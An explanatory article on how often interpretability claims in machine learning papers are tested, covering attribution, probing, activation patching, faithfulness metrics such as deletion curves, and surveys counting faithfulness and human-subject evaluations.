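# How often interpretability claims in machine learning papers are validated

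## What an interpretability claim says and what would test it

Interpretability research tries to explain how machine learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. A researcher with access to a network can read every weight and record the intermediate values, or activations, that each layer computes for a given input, but these numbers mean little to a human reader. Interpretability methods, also called explainable AI (XAI), turn them into something a person can follow. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms".

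A paper in this field usually proposes a method, applies it to a model and states that the result shows how or why the model behaves as it does. This statement is an interpretability claim. It is factual and could be false, so a reader may ask whether the researchers ran any test that could have disproved it. Surveys have counted how often papers include such a test, and their figures depend on which claims and tests they counted.

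### The main methods

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to one output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. Many versions compute a gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. In an example from *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, and the viewer concludes that the ears made the network answer "cat". Two widely used tools compute similar scores in other ways. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features.

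A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank's model might learn that the same application would have been approved with less existing debt.

Researchers use the remaining methods to look inside the network, and research that relies on these methods is called mechanistic interpretability. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations at one layer alone (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of learned features. It has more features than the vector has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers hope that each feature matches a concept they can name.

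Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Ablation is a cruder edit that overwrites the activation with zeros or an average. Researchers usually make many such edits to find a circuit, which is a set of components that together produce one behaviour.

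According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were applied to models with billions of parameters only by mid-2024. A sample of papers from 2018 will therefore contain rather different claims from a sample from 2025.

### Three claims in one sentence

An invented abstract might read: "Our method reveals that the model picks its verbs by tracking whether the subject is plural, which makes its choices transparent to users." The sentence contains three claims: that the explanation is faithful to the model's computation, that a representation of plurality causes the choice of verb, and that the explanation helps people. An experiment that supports one of these claims may provide no evidence for the others.

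Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce persuasive reasons whatever the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A few sensible-looking examples, which the literature calls anecdotal evidence, test plausibility at most. When an example looks odd, inspecting it doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Nauta and colleagues point out that a strange explanation may accurately reflect a badly trained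 model.

A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model, without counting how good people think the explanation is. If a heatmap marks certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the output, and deleting the lowest-scoring words should not. Researchers measure comprehensiveness (how much the output changes without the top-ranked words) and sufficiency (how well those words alone preserve it). Another check resets the model's weights to random values. If the heatmap looks the same afterwards, it did not depend on what the model learned. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere because explanations simplify, so they ask researchers to report how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs instead of simply calling it faithful or unfaithful.

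Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. Suppose a decision tree reproduces 98% of a lending model's decisions and splits on postcode. The model may still be responding to income, which varies with postcode. To find out, a researcher has to change the postcode, hold income fixed and see whether the model's decisions change. To test a claim about a component inside a model, a researcher has to edit that component and also make a comparison edit elsewhere to check that the effect is specific.

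A claim that an explanation helps people should be tested in an experiment on people. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends a randomised experiment in which some participants see the explanation and others see only the input and the prediction, and the researchers compare how well both groups perform a defined task. Many studies instead measure whether participants understood the explanation or found it intuitive, which is different from whether it improved their performance. Hullman adds that the task must leave room for improvement, since otherwise a null result reveals little about the explanation.

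Better user performance does not establish that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the maps that highlight content words and would do better at their task, although no map reflected the model's reasoning.

### Levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what task they do, and later surveys use their scheme. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its intended users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay participants and simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation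 (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants and scores explanations by a computed proxy, such as the number of features in a rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of model.

These levels do not correspond exactly to the three claims. A participant who picks the better-looking explanation is judging plausibility. The definition of the functional level has also changed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes it as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. A paper that reports only how short its rules are therefore has a functional evaluation under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition but not under the survey's.

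### The causal ladder

Judea Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions into three rungs by the evidence they require, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to chatbots' refusal of requests in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. On the rung of association, a researcher observes that certain activations predict refusal. On the rung of intervention, the researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes. On the top rung, a counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as the claim that a particular edit would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that got past the safeguards.

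Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the intervention rung. They argue that a counterfactual also needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. That boundary is open to dispute, because an experimenter can rerun a network on the identical input with one activation changed, which isn't possible with a patient. Reviewers who draw the boundary as strictly as Joshi and colleagues do will find more overstatement in the literature.

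### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A language model chooses correctly between "is" and "are" 96% of the time in sentences such as "The keys on the table ___ old". Half the sentences have plural subjects. A probe on layer 6 identifies with 95% accuracy whether the subject is plural. The researchers then run three more experiments.

| Evidence | Invented result | What the researchers may say | What remains unsupported |
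|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95% accuracy, against 58% for a probe trained on random labels | Subject number is decodable from layer 6 | The model uses it |
| Ablation of the probe's direction | Correct verbs fall from 96% to 61%; ablating a random direction leaves 95% | Removing this direction impairs agreement on these sentences | This direction is the whole mechanism |
| Patching along that direction from plural into singular sentences | The model switches to "are" in 87% of pairs | What the direction carries is enough to switch the verb in such pairs | No other route exists, or the result holds for other kinds of sentence |
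| People predicting the model's verb | 71% correct with the probe's reading on screen, 52% without | The reading helps these participants on these sentences | The explanation is faithful, or helps in real work |

The probe's score of 95% needs a baseline, because a flexible classifier can memorise. The baseline is the score of the same probe trained on random labels, and the gap between the two scores, here 37 points, is the probe's selectivity. Even a selective probe shows only correlation, not that the model uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a property was pure noise with respect to the task, and their probes still recovered it well above chance.

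In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found the same gap in small models that learn to close nested brackets. Their probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Other edits indicated that the depth information helped steer that attention, so the deletion result did not prove that the information was unused.

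Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran a real counterpart of the ablation step on BERT, an earlier language model. They replaced an activation h with

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ),

where b₁ to bₖ are directions that their probes found for subject number and each λ is the activation's coordinate along one of them. Setting α to 1 erases the number information and should reduce verb choice to a coin toss. Setting it to 2 or more pushes the activation to the opposite number and should make the verbs wrong. With α at 5 and eight directions, an edit at layer 8 took BERT from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. The same edit to words that carry no number did not harm the model's predictions of those words, whereas an edit along eight random directions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8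 on average.

Hao and Linzen's edit had no effect in layers 10 to 12 when it used directions that the probes had learned at the subject's position. When they trained the probes at the verb's position instead, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%, so the first result did not show that grammatical number had stopped mattering in those layers.

Patching can run in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not symmetric. Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. When a behaviour needs two components, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one disrupts it. When either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one appears to do no damage because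 the other takes over. Real models contain such backups. A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine a part that tracks the property but doesn't affect the output with an unrelated part that does.

In the experiment on people, a participant who ignored the explanation and always picked the grammatical verb would score 96% on ordinary sentences, because the model is right 96% of the time. The invented study therefore uses a set of sentences on which the model is wrong half the time. This fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of forward simulation, in which participants must predict the model's output whether or not it is correct. Testing whether a copy editor would catch more of the model's errors with the probe's reading on screen would take a separate, application-grounded study.

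### The early critiques

Complaints that researchers don't test their interpretability claims are about as old as the current wave of methods. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that such claims may have a "quasi-scientific character". He asked researchers to define the term and, for explanations produced after the fact, to state an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. He also warned that explanations tuned to satisfy people could be plausible but misleading.

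In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) extended this criticism to machine learning as a whole, arguing that papers present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" but never defined the term precisely enough to measure, and a later paper repeated the explanation as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt included their own papers among the offenders and recommended that speculation be labelled as such.

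Leavitt and Morcos argued that researchers too often take for granted that a method reflects the model and that the examples shown represent the phenomenon. A striking picture makes this worse because it gives viewers a feeling of understanding even if it is inaccurate. They accepted intuition as a starting point, but wanted researchers to then state hypotheses with a null outcome, take measurements, and run controlled experiments on people when a method is claimed to help them.

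Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make a similar demand of newer work, that its claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say causal methods offer more testable hypotheses than heatmaps did, but find many of the results too unstable for debugging a model. Editing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same edit works on one input and fails on a similar one, and very different features can appear to control the same behaviour.

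## How many method papers test explanations against the model

Two surveys have counted how often researchers test the explanations in papers at the main machine learning conferences. Nauta and colleagues read papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that one in three new methods was supported only by a few examples. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 later papers, and found that researchers reported testing faithfulness in 56% of them. The two surveys measured different things, so their figures don't show a trend.

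### Papers from 2014 to 2020

Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and the like, which left 494, then kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a model. The survey's main figures describe the 312 of these that introduced a new method. The reviewers read only the main text, so they did not count tests that appeared only in an appendix.

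Among the 312 papers, 33% relied on anecdotal evidence alone and 58% included some quantitative evaluation (22% ran a user study). The remaining 9% or so went beyond examples but didn't measure anything. Between 2016 and 2020, the quantitative share rose slightly and the anecdotal share fell. Earlier reviews had found less testing. Adadi and Berrada reported in 2018 that 5% of papers measured interpretability, and Nunes and Jannach found an evaluation beyond toy examples in 21% of 190 studies published between 1990 and 2017. Nauta and colleagues see the difference as a sign of progress, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect their choice of conferences.

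A quantitative evaluation does not have to involve the model. The survey sorts evaluations by twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (its word for faithfulness), compactness (how short the explanation is) and coherence (whether it agrees with what people expect). Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often coherence. A typical coherence test measures how much a heatmap overlaps with a box annotators drew around the object. If a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and fail this test.

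The survey's catalogue of evaluation methods lists 64 different papers under correctness, or 18% of the 361. Another 12 papers checked whether the highlighted part of the input was enough to preserve the output, or whether removing that part changed it, which brings the share to 21%. A further 17 measured how often a simpler stand-in model gave the same outputs as the original, which brings it to 26%. This last check is weak because two models can reach the same answers by different routes, and Nauta and colleagues warn against treating it as a test of correctness. So between 18% and 26% of the papers tested an explanation against the model, depending on which checks count. Sixty-two papers, almost as many as the catalogue lists under correctness, compared explanations with what annotators or domain experts expected to see.

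### How a deletion test works

Incremental deletion is the most common correctness test in the catalogue, with 31 papers. The researcher deletes the input features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's output after each deletion. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, compares this fall with the fall under a random order and notes that the test needs no human annotation.

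Suppose a classifier reads the review "Superb cast, tight script" and gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. The explanation ranks the words in the order "superb", "tight", "cast", "script".

| Words deleted | Probability, explanation's order | Probability, average over random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

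Researchers usually summarise each column by the area under its curve, which is 0.53 for the explanation and 0.65 for the random orders. The explanation's lower area is evidence in its favour. In the reverse test, insertion, researchers start from an empty input and add the top-ranked features first. The output should then rise quickly.

Deletion creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. After two deletions the review reads "cast, script", which nobody would write. The probability may have fallen because the deleted words mattered or because the classifier behaves erratically on fragments. Deleting words in random order partly controls for this because it also produces fragments, but some deletions distort an input more than others. In images, even the shape of the blanked-out area can reveal what was there.

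The deletion test also requires a value to replace the removed pixels, such as black, grey, blur or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 photographs and a standard image classifier. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value, so a researcher could make a favoured method rank first by choosing a value that suits it.

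They proved that this happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 5. Setting each feature to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second feature looks more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 to each feature changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first feature looks more important. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are therefore optimal when features are set to zero, and methods that use the gradient alone are optimal when noise is added.

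None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried removed an image's information while keeping the image natural. The classifier still confidently named a class for most images made entirely of replacement values. Insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion, but 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a related failure, in which heatmaps optimised for these scores kept scoring highly even after the researchers disabled the internal features behind the original prediction.

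Some researchers address this problem by filling the gaps with generated content or with values from real data. Hooker and colleagues instead retrained the model on inputs without the deleted features, so that it had seen such inputs before the test, but Nauta and colleagues point out that the result then describes the retrained model, not the original. A third option is to include such edits in the model's training in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a set of edits within a stated tolerance and training has already exposed the model to edits of that kind.

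Even in a well-run test, how well an explanation scores can depend on the measure used. Suppose a review contains two glowing words, and either one alone is enough for the classifier to label the review positive. An explanation that names only one of them scores well on sufficiency, because that word preserves the prediction by itself, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other word preserves the prediction when the first is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either can also disagree in this way with a third measure, infidelity, which checks whether the explanation's scores predict how much the output changes when the input does. They conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of measure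 by what the explanation is for.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups, 18 of which directly target faithfulness. Few of the proposed measures set a threshold for a good score, so researchers can report a faithfulness result without stating what result would have counted as failure.

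### What recent papers say they tested

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the large general machine learning conferences, held between 2023 and 2025. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then kept the papers that were presented as mainly about explainability. Srinivas, a co-author of the survey, admits in a 2026 retrospective, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that papers counted as interpretability research simply because they were presented as such. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

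| What the paper says about itself | Average | Range across the six meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% | 75–80% |
| It ran experiments to validate faithfulness | 56% | 49–63% |
| It proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% | 13–24% |
| It formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% | 7–16% |

The 56% is the share of papers that the language model judged to meet the criterion "claims to conduct faithfulness experiments". Moshkovitz and colleagues say they did not ask it to judge whether those experiments were any good. A paper with a single deletion curve, an arbitrary replacement value and no random baseline could count as a yes, and so could a paper that called a comparison with human annotations a faithfulness test. Apart from errors by the language model, the figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of papers with sound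 tests. Even so, more than four papers in ten did not say they had run such a test.

Few papers formally define explainability, which makes the 56% harder to interpret. About 20% of the papers described themselves as mainly theoretical, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found on closer reading that the theory usually dealt with side issues. A paper can test faithfulness without a mathematical definition of explainability, but it still has to specify what the explanation implies about the model, and readers can't assume that it does.

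As a check, the survey applied the same procedure to 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference, and found faithfulness shares of 62% and 55%. It reports 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but the published fractions fit samples of only 26 and 56. Samples that small can't rule out a sizeable difference between the fields.

### What practitioners do

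Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, how they had checked the explanations in a recent project. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated correctness. Five of the eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three were unsure.

Respondents could choose several answers. The most common, at 44%, was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, while 38% ran sanity checks suited to their problem and 35% used a quantitative metric. Another answer, that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, was also chosen by 44%. Still, 76% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so many respondents were satisfied with explanations they had no firm way of checking. These percentages are rough because there were only 34 respondents, and people who found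 explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

### Models that are interpretable by design

By their own description, about half of the papers in the recent survey mainly studied models that are interpretable by construction. A reader is supposed to be able to follow such a model directly, without a separate (post-hoc) explanation. Nauta and colleagues found that some researchers skip evaluation for this reason. If that reason is sound, many of the papers without a faithfulness test did not need one.

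The classic case for the exemption comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may not describe how the model computes them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She compares COMPAS with a model whose whole computation can be read in three rules about age and past crimes, and reports that this model is equally accurate.

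The results in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) fit this argument. The researchers used explanations as prediction rules on three credit datasets. Explanations taken directly from a rule-based model never produced a false positive, while LIME's had false positive rates of 3.3% to 19.8%. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, likewise say that faithfulness is "given by construction" in such models.

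Jacovi and Goldberg disagree, arguing that researchers should test claims of inherent interpretability with the same methods they use for post-hoc explanations. Their example is attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others in many language models. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

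Concept bottleneck models raise the same problem. One that identifies birds, for example, first scores an image for named concepts, such as black wings, and then predicts the species from the scores. The concepts are meant to explain the prediction, but training can put extra information into the scores. A score of 0.87 rather than 0.83 for black wings might hint at the species for reasons unrelated to wings. Researchers call this leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that it hides the model's reasoning from the people overseeing it.

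Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. But he also relies on a test, in which a researcher replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones and checks whether the final predictions improve. A model that ignored its concepts would fail, so passing is evidence that the concepts matter. The model may still use other information, though, so the concepts may not be the full explanation.

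Other authors take positions in between. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that an interpretable design doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning, but values such designs because they make spurious steps easier to find. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models such as decision trees need explaining.

The exemption seems right when the explanation is the entire model. There is no point testing a three-rule list for faithfulness, although researchers would still have to test whether people understand it, especially if it grew to three hundred rules. The exemption seems wrong when the explanation is one part of a neural network, such as attention weights or concept scores, and information can bypass that part or be encoded in it in ways the explanation doesn't show.

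The survey doesn't separate these cases, but it found that only 16% of the papers mainly studied models other than neural networks. Even if all of those models were rule lists, small trees and the like, these papers would make up only about a third of the by-design group. Excluding them all would raise the share of papers reporting a faithfulness test from 56% to at most 67%. These estimates are rough because the by-design question seems to have covered a wider set of papers. At ICML 2023, for instance, the published percentages are consistent with 52 papers for that question and 38 for most of the others.

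### Did practice improve between the surveys?

The headline figures, 58% and 56%, suggest that nothing changed. But they count different things in different papers.

| | Nauta and colleagues | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2014–2020 | 2023–2025 |
| Conferences | Twelve, including data mining and web search | Three, all general machine learning |
| Search | Keywords in titles | Keywords in abstracts |
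| Papers behind the figure | 312 that introduce a method | 617 on explainability, 77% mainly proposing a method |
| Who classified them | Human reviewers, main text only | A language model |
| What the figure counts | Any quantitative evaluation | A stated test of faithfulness |

The recent 56% is more comparable to the earlier survey's narrower count, in which 18% to 26% of papers tested explanations against the model, so the share has at least doubled. Some of the increase is probably real, since the earlier survey had already found quantitative evaluation becoming more common, and researchers now have many more metrics to choose from. But some of it must come from the method of counting, because human reviewers who sorted each test by what it measured would have rejected some tests that a language model accepted based on the paper's description. The subject matter has also changed, with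 31% of the recent papers mainly about concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders. Measuring the improvement would require applying one set of rules to papers from both periods, which neither survey did.

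## How many papers test explanations on people

Estimates of how often researchers test their explanations on people range from under 1% of papers to over 50%, and both extremes come from one survey. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 128 papers that reported an evaluation with people. That is 0.7% of all the explainability papers the survey's search returned, but 54% of the papers that the team read and judged to be on topic. Other surveys report figures in between because they started from different sets of papers and counted different things as a test.

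### From 18,254 papers to 128

Suh and colleagues, mostly researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, spent three months with a research librarian refining two searches of Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. In the first, they looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English, which left 18,254 papers.

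The second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase suggesting human testing, such as "user interview" or "human feedback", which left 253. Three people scored each paper. They set aside 16 as off topic, mostly reviews and philosophical arguments, and found that 128 of the remaining 237, or 54%, included an evaluation with people. (The paper also gives this share as 56%, which is incorrect.) Ashley Suh recalls in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that the team had expected 30% to 40% of explainability papers to include human validation.

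The other 109 papers mentioned people but did not show people the explanations. Some researchers trained a model on data from people or compared its explanations with labels drawn by annotators. Others argued that their model was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Suh and colleagues took their scoring rule from a 2017 paper by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, who urged the field to draw on the social sciences. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited the 2017 paper, and 6 of those 11 included a human evaluation, about the same rate as among the rest.

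### Why 0.7% is a lower bound

Nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers. These papers were counted as having no human evaluation because their titles and abstracts did not contain a phrase that matched the search. The published search string can easily miss human evaluations, because it requires "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The second list does not include "study", although "user study" is the field's usual name for this kind of research. "Participant" is not in the search string, and "survey" appears only in a rule that excludes papers with that word in the title.

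The search would miss a paper whose abstract says "In a user study, 200 participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they saw our explanations." It would also miss one whose abstract says "we evaluated the method with twelve engineers", and any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text.

Suh and colleagues' data can't support their further claim that, of every 1,000 papers that don't explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide empirical validation. All 128 validated papers came from the group that did mention humans, so the count doesn't show how many of the others ran a study.

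Searches with broader terms have found more user studies. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, searched three databases using terms that included "user study" and "user survey", and followed up frequently cited papers. They found 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022, 92 more than Suh and colleagues found in a more recent search. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found 52 publications with user studies on saliency maps for images alone, counting only those that measured how well people performed a task. Rong, Seidel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched for "user study" and "participant" and found only 97 papers, but they searched only selected conferences.

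*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection, with 607 explainability papers that include user studies. The 607 can't simply replace the 128, because Pičulin and colleagues aimed to collect user studies rather than measure their share of the literature, and some of the papers may lie outside the Scopus search. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%.

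The denominator is probably too large as well. A paper is counted if its abstract uses a phrase like "explainable AI", even if the researchers only applied an existing tool and claimed nothing about what people would understand. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming that 16 in every 253 papers across the whole set were off topic, which barely changes the result. But that rate comes from papers that mention user testing, which are a poor sample for estimating how many of the rest are irrelevant.

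Both problems lower the share, so 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. The authors reply that even a tenfold error would leave only 7% of papers with a human evaluation. An error that large would mean that about 1,280 papers had one, rather than the 128 they found. Their broader conclusion is therefore much better supported than the claim in their title. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the 18,001 papers would give an estimate instead of a lower bound.

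The 54% covers only papers whose abstracts used terms for human testing. One would expect the share to be high among such papers, so the figure isn't an estimate for the field either.

### The other counts

The table lists these figures alongside those from the conference surveys by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues, and from Keane and colleagues' 2021 survey of counterfactual explanations.

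| Survey | Sampling frame | Unit | Numerator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract | Paper | 128 of 18,254 with a human evaluation | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | The subset that also had human-testing terms and was on topic | Paper | 128 of 237 with a human evaluation | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | Paper on explainability | About 68 of 617 with a user study | 11% |
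| Nauta and colleagues | Twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Paper introducing a method | About 69 of 312 with a user study | 22% |
| Keane and colleagues | Literature on counterfactual explanations, to 2021 | Paper | 36 of 117 with any user study | 31% |
| Keane and colleagues | The same literature | Paper | 25 of 117 that tested their own method on users | 21% |
| Keane and colleagues | The same literature | Method | 7 of 100 compared with another method in a user study | 7% |

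The drop from 22% to 11% between the two conference surveys doesn't show that user studies have become rarer, because the surveys sampled different papers. The earlier survey covered a wider range of conferences and included only papers with a new method. In the recent survey, 19% of the papers are on mechanistic interpretability, and research on a model's internal components often makes no claim about ordinary users. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they left out, and suspect that machine learning researchers avoid them because they are slow and expensive.

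Keane and colleagues' three shares cover the same literature, but each counts papers with a more specific kind of test. Almost a third of the papers had some user study, but many of these only checked whether counterfactual explanations in general were better than no explanation. Such a study may support the whole approach without supporting any particular algorithm. Twenty-five papers tested the method they proposed, which is 21% of all 117 papers, or 25% of the 100 that proposed a method. Only seven compared one method with another.

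*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney et al., 2022) describes the 7% both as the share of methods whose specific functions were tested on users and as the share tested against a competing method. These differ because researchers can test a method's new feature without comparing the method with a rival. The 7% is based on a count of seven comparisons.

Many counterfactual methods look for the smallest edit that changes the model's answer, on the assumption that people find small edits most plausible. Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce their own counterfactuals for images of handwritten digits and doodles that a model had misclassified. People made larger, meaningful edits that moved the image towards a typical member of the other class. A method that hasn't been tested on people can therefore score very well on closeness, the usual computed measure, while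 producing explanations unlike the ones people would give.

### Baselines and placebos

The number of user studies doesn't show how good they are. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies they analysed lacked a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations, reproducibility or a discussion of limitations, and that the participants and tasks were little like those in real use. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that researchers adopted user studies before anyone had worked out guidelines for them, and now reuse questionable protocols whose results are hard to compare.

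Some of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues counted as validation were very thin. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

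A baseline matters because people usually see an explanation together with the model's prediction, and the prediction alone may help them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments on this question, and the exclusions give a rough idea of how often the baseline is missing. After the first round of screening, 235 reports described a behavioural experiment on a relevant type of explanation and measured how well people did. Haag excluded 82 of them (35%) because they had no control group that worked unaided or with only the AI's predictions. Some of those studies may have had a good reason to omit one, such as comparing two kinds of explanation, but they can't show that either kind was better than no explanation.

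A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information, is a stricter control. If participants who see a placebo do as well as those who see the real explanation, the content of the real explanation didn't help them. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues at a photocopier, where people let a stranger go first almost as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one.

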